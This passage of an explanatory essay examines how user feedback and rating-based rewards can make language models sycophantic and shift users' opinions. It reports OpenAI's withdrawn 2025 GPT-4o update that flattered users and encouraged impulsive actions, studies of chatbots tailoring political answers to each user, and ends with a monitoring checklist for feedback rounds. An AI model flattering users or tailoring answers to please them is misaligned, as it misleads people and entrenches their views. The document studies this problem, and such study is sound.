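A model in which everybody moves the same fraction towards one policy cannot produce a rise in disagreement. One possible reason for the difference is that users do not all receive the same answer. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested chatbots with scripted users who differed only in their stated politics. GPT consistently accommodated users' views, while Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. A chatbot that agrees with each camp may strengthen the views people already hold. The experiments in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which involved 3,285 people, suggest that sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism) has this effect.

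### When user feedback changes the model

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. It had made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

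In voting terms, the update gave ordinary users more weight alongside the people and criteria that already shaped the model. The case is good evidence that user feedback can contribute to an unwanted change. But it does not isolate the effect of the ratings, because OpenAI had combined several changes and described its explanation as an early assessment. The problem also appeared within days, too soon to have depended on a lasting change in users' opinions.

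OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. The new version did well on automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the company's deployment tests specifically measured sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the users' response.

Experiments show that such a trial can mislead, because the same conversation can change people's judgment and raise the score they give the model. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and rated its responses 9% higher in quality.

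The newer evidence supports the reward more clearly than the influence. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people each discuss policy with one of four versions of a model. Participants found the version told to put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. How often they changed their opinions did not differ significantly between versions, though with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small effect.

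After the failed update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but a model can influence long-term satisfaction too. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants found every tested version of a chatbot more competent and useful over successive sessions. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found that talking to an AI about an emotional experience made people more willing to choose an AI later, even if they had originally asked for a human. Rising satisfaction may therefore reflect familiarity as well as a better model.

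### When people switch models instead of changing their minds

The group of raters can also change because dissatisfied people leave. Suppose the model always gives the response at 1 and the 40 raters at 9 move to a competitor. The standard deviation among raters then falls from 3.79 to 1.39, although nobody has changed their mind. Even max-min cannot protect people who have left, just as it cannot protect people who never signed up as raters.

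Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) tested how such sorting could affect models in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. They trained two copies of each of three open models, one on simulated feedback from a group that was 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other on feedback from a group with those proportions reversed. The two copies gave different answers to 12 to 41% of new survey questions on which the parties were far apart. Some of these differences could be random variation between training runs, but the average difference followed party lines in every run.

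Pooling the feedback largely prevented the split. In a test on a smaller model, disagreement between the copies fell from 31.9% with separate feedback to 3.8% when both learned from the whole population's feedback. The researchers also simulated 5,000 users who repeatedly chose among four models, each of which learned from its own users. Small initial differences between the models could grow as they attracted different audiences, but only if users cared enough about whether a model matched their politics and the models responded strongly enough to feedback.

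### Evidence for the whole loop

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies how people and a language model influence each other. In its mathematical model, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own observations and the language model's advice, and the language model learns from them in turn. People treat the advice as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the language model earlier, so they count their own beliefs twice.

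Let a be how much the model trusts each person and b how much each person trusts the model. With n people, the group's estimates fail to settle on the truth if n × a × b is greater than 1. For 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough. The theorem concerns questions with a correct answer, so it doesn't apply directly to matters of taste. It also assumes that people don't share their estimates with each other and that trust doesn't fall as the group grows.

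The researchers then looked for signs of a loop in WildChat, a collection of 167,062 people's conversations with GPT models. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages turned downwards when new model versions arrived. Over the whole period, though, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. In an analysis that followed heavy users individually, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant drop. Variety of concepts also differs from variety of opinion, since people can discuss fewer subjects but disagree about them as much as before. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and suggest randomised trials, which AI companies are best placed to run.

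### What to monitor between rounds

1. Ask the same raters the same questions before and after each round, without showing them the model's answers. Include people who have not used the model, because news and other events also change opinions.
2. Record how often each topic comes up in raters' own use of the model. A rater who has never discussed immigration with it is unlikely to have picked up its view of immigration.
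3. Measure the overall spread of opinion, the gap between the main camps and the distance each camp has moved. Any one of these can improve while another gets worse.
4. Count who stops using the model or giving feedback, and compare their earlier views with those of the people who stay.
5. Have raters judge a fixed set of responses in every round alongside the new ones. If votes on the fixed set change, the cause is the raters and not the responses. Check separately that the new responses still cover a range of positions.
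6. Apply the rule to the first round's votes as well as the latest ones. If the winners differ, use the returning raters to find out whether opinions shifted or the panel changed.
7. Ask the model the same questions as users with different stated views. If its answers change, measure its influence on each group separately.
8. Train a copy without the newest feedback signal, and test both versions for accuracy and sycophancy. Let a bad result block the release even if users prefer the new version, as OpenAI committed to doing after withdrawing its update.
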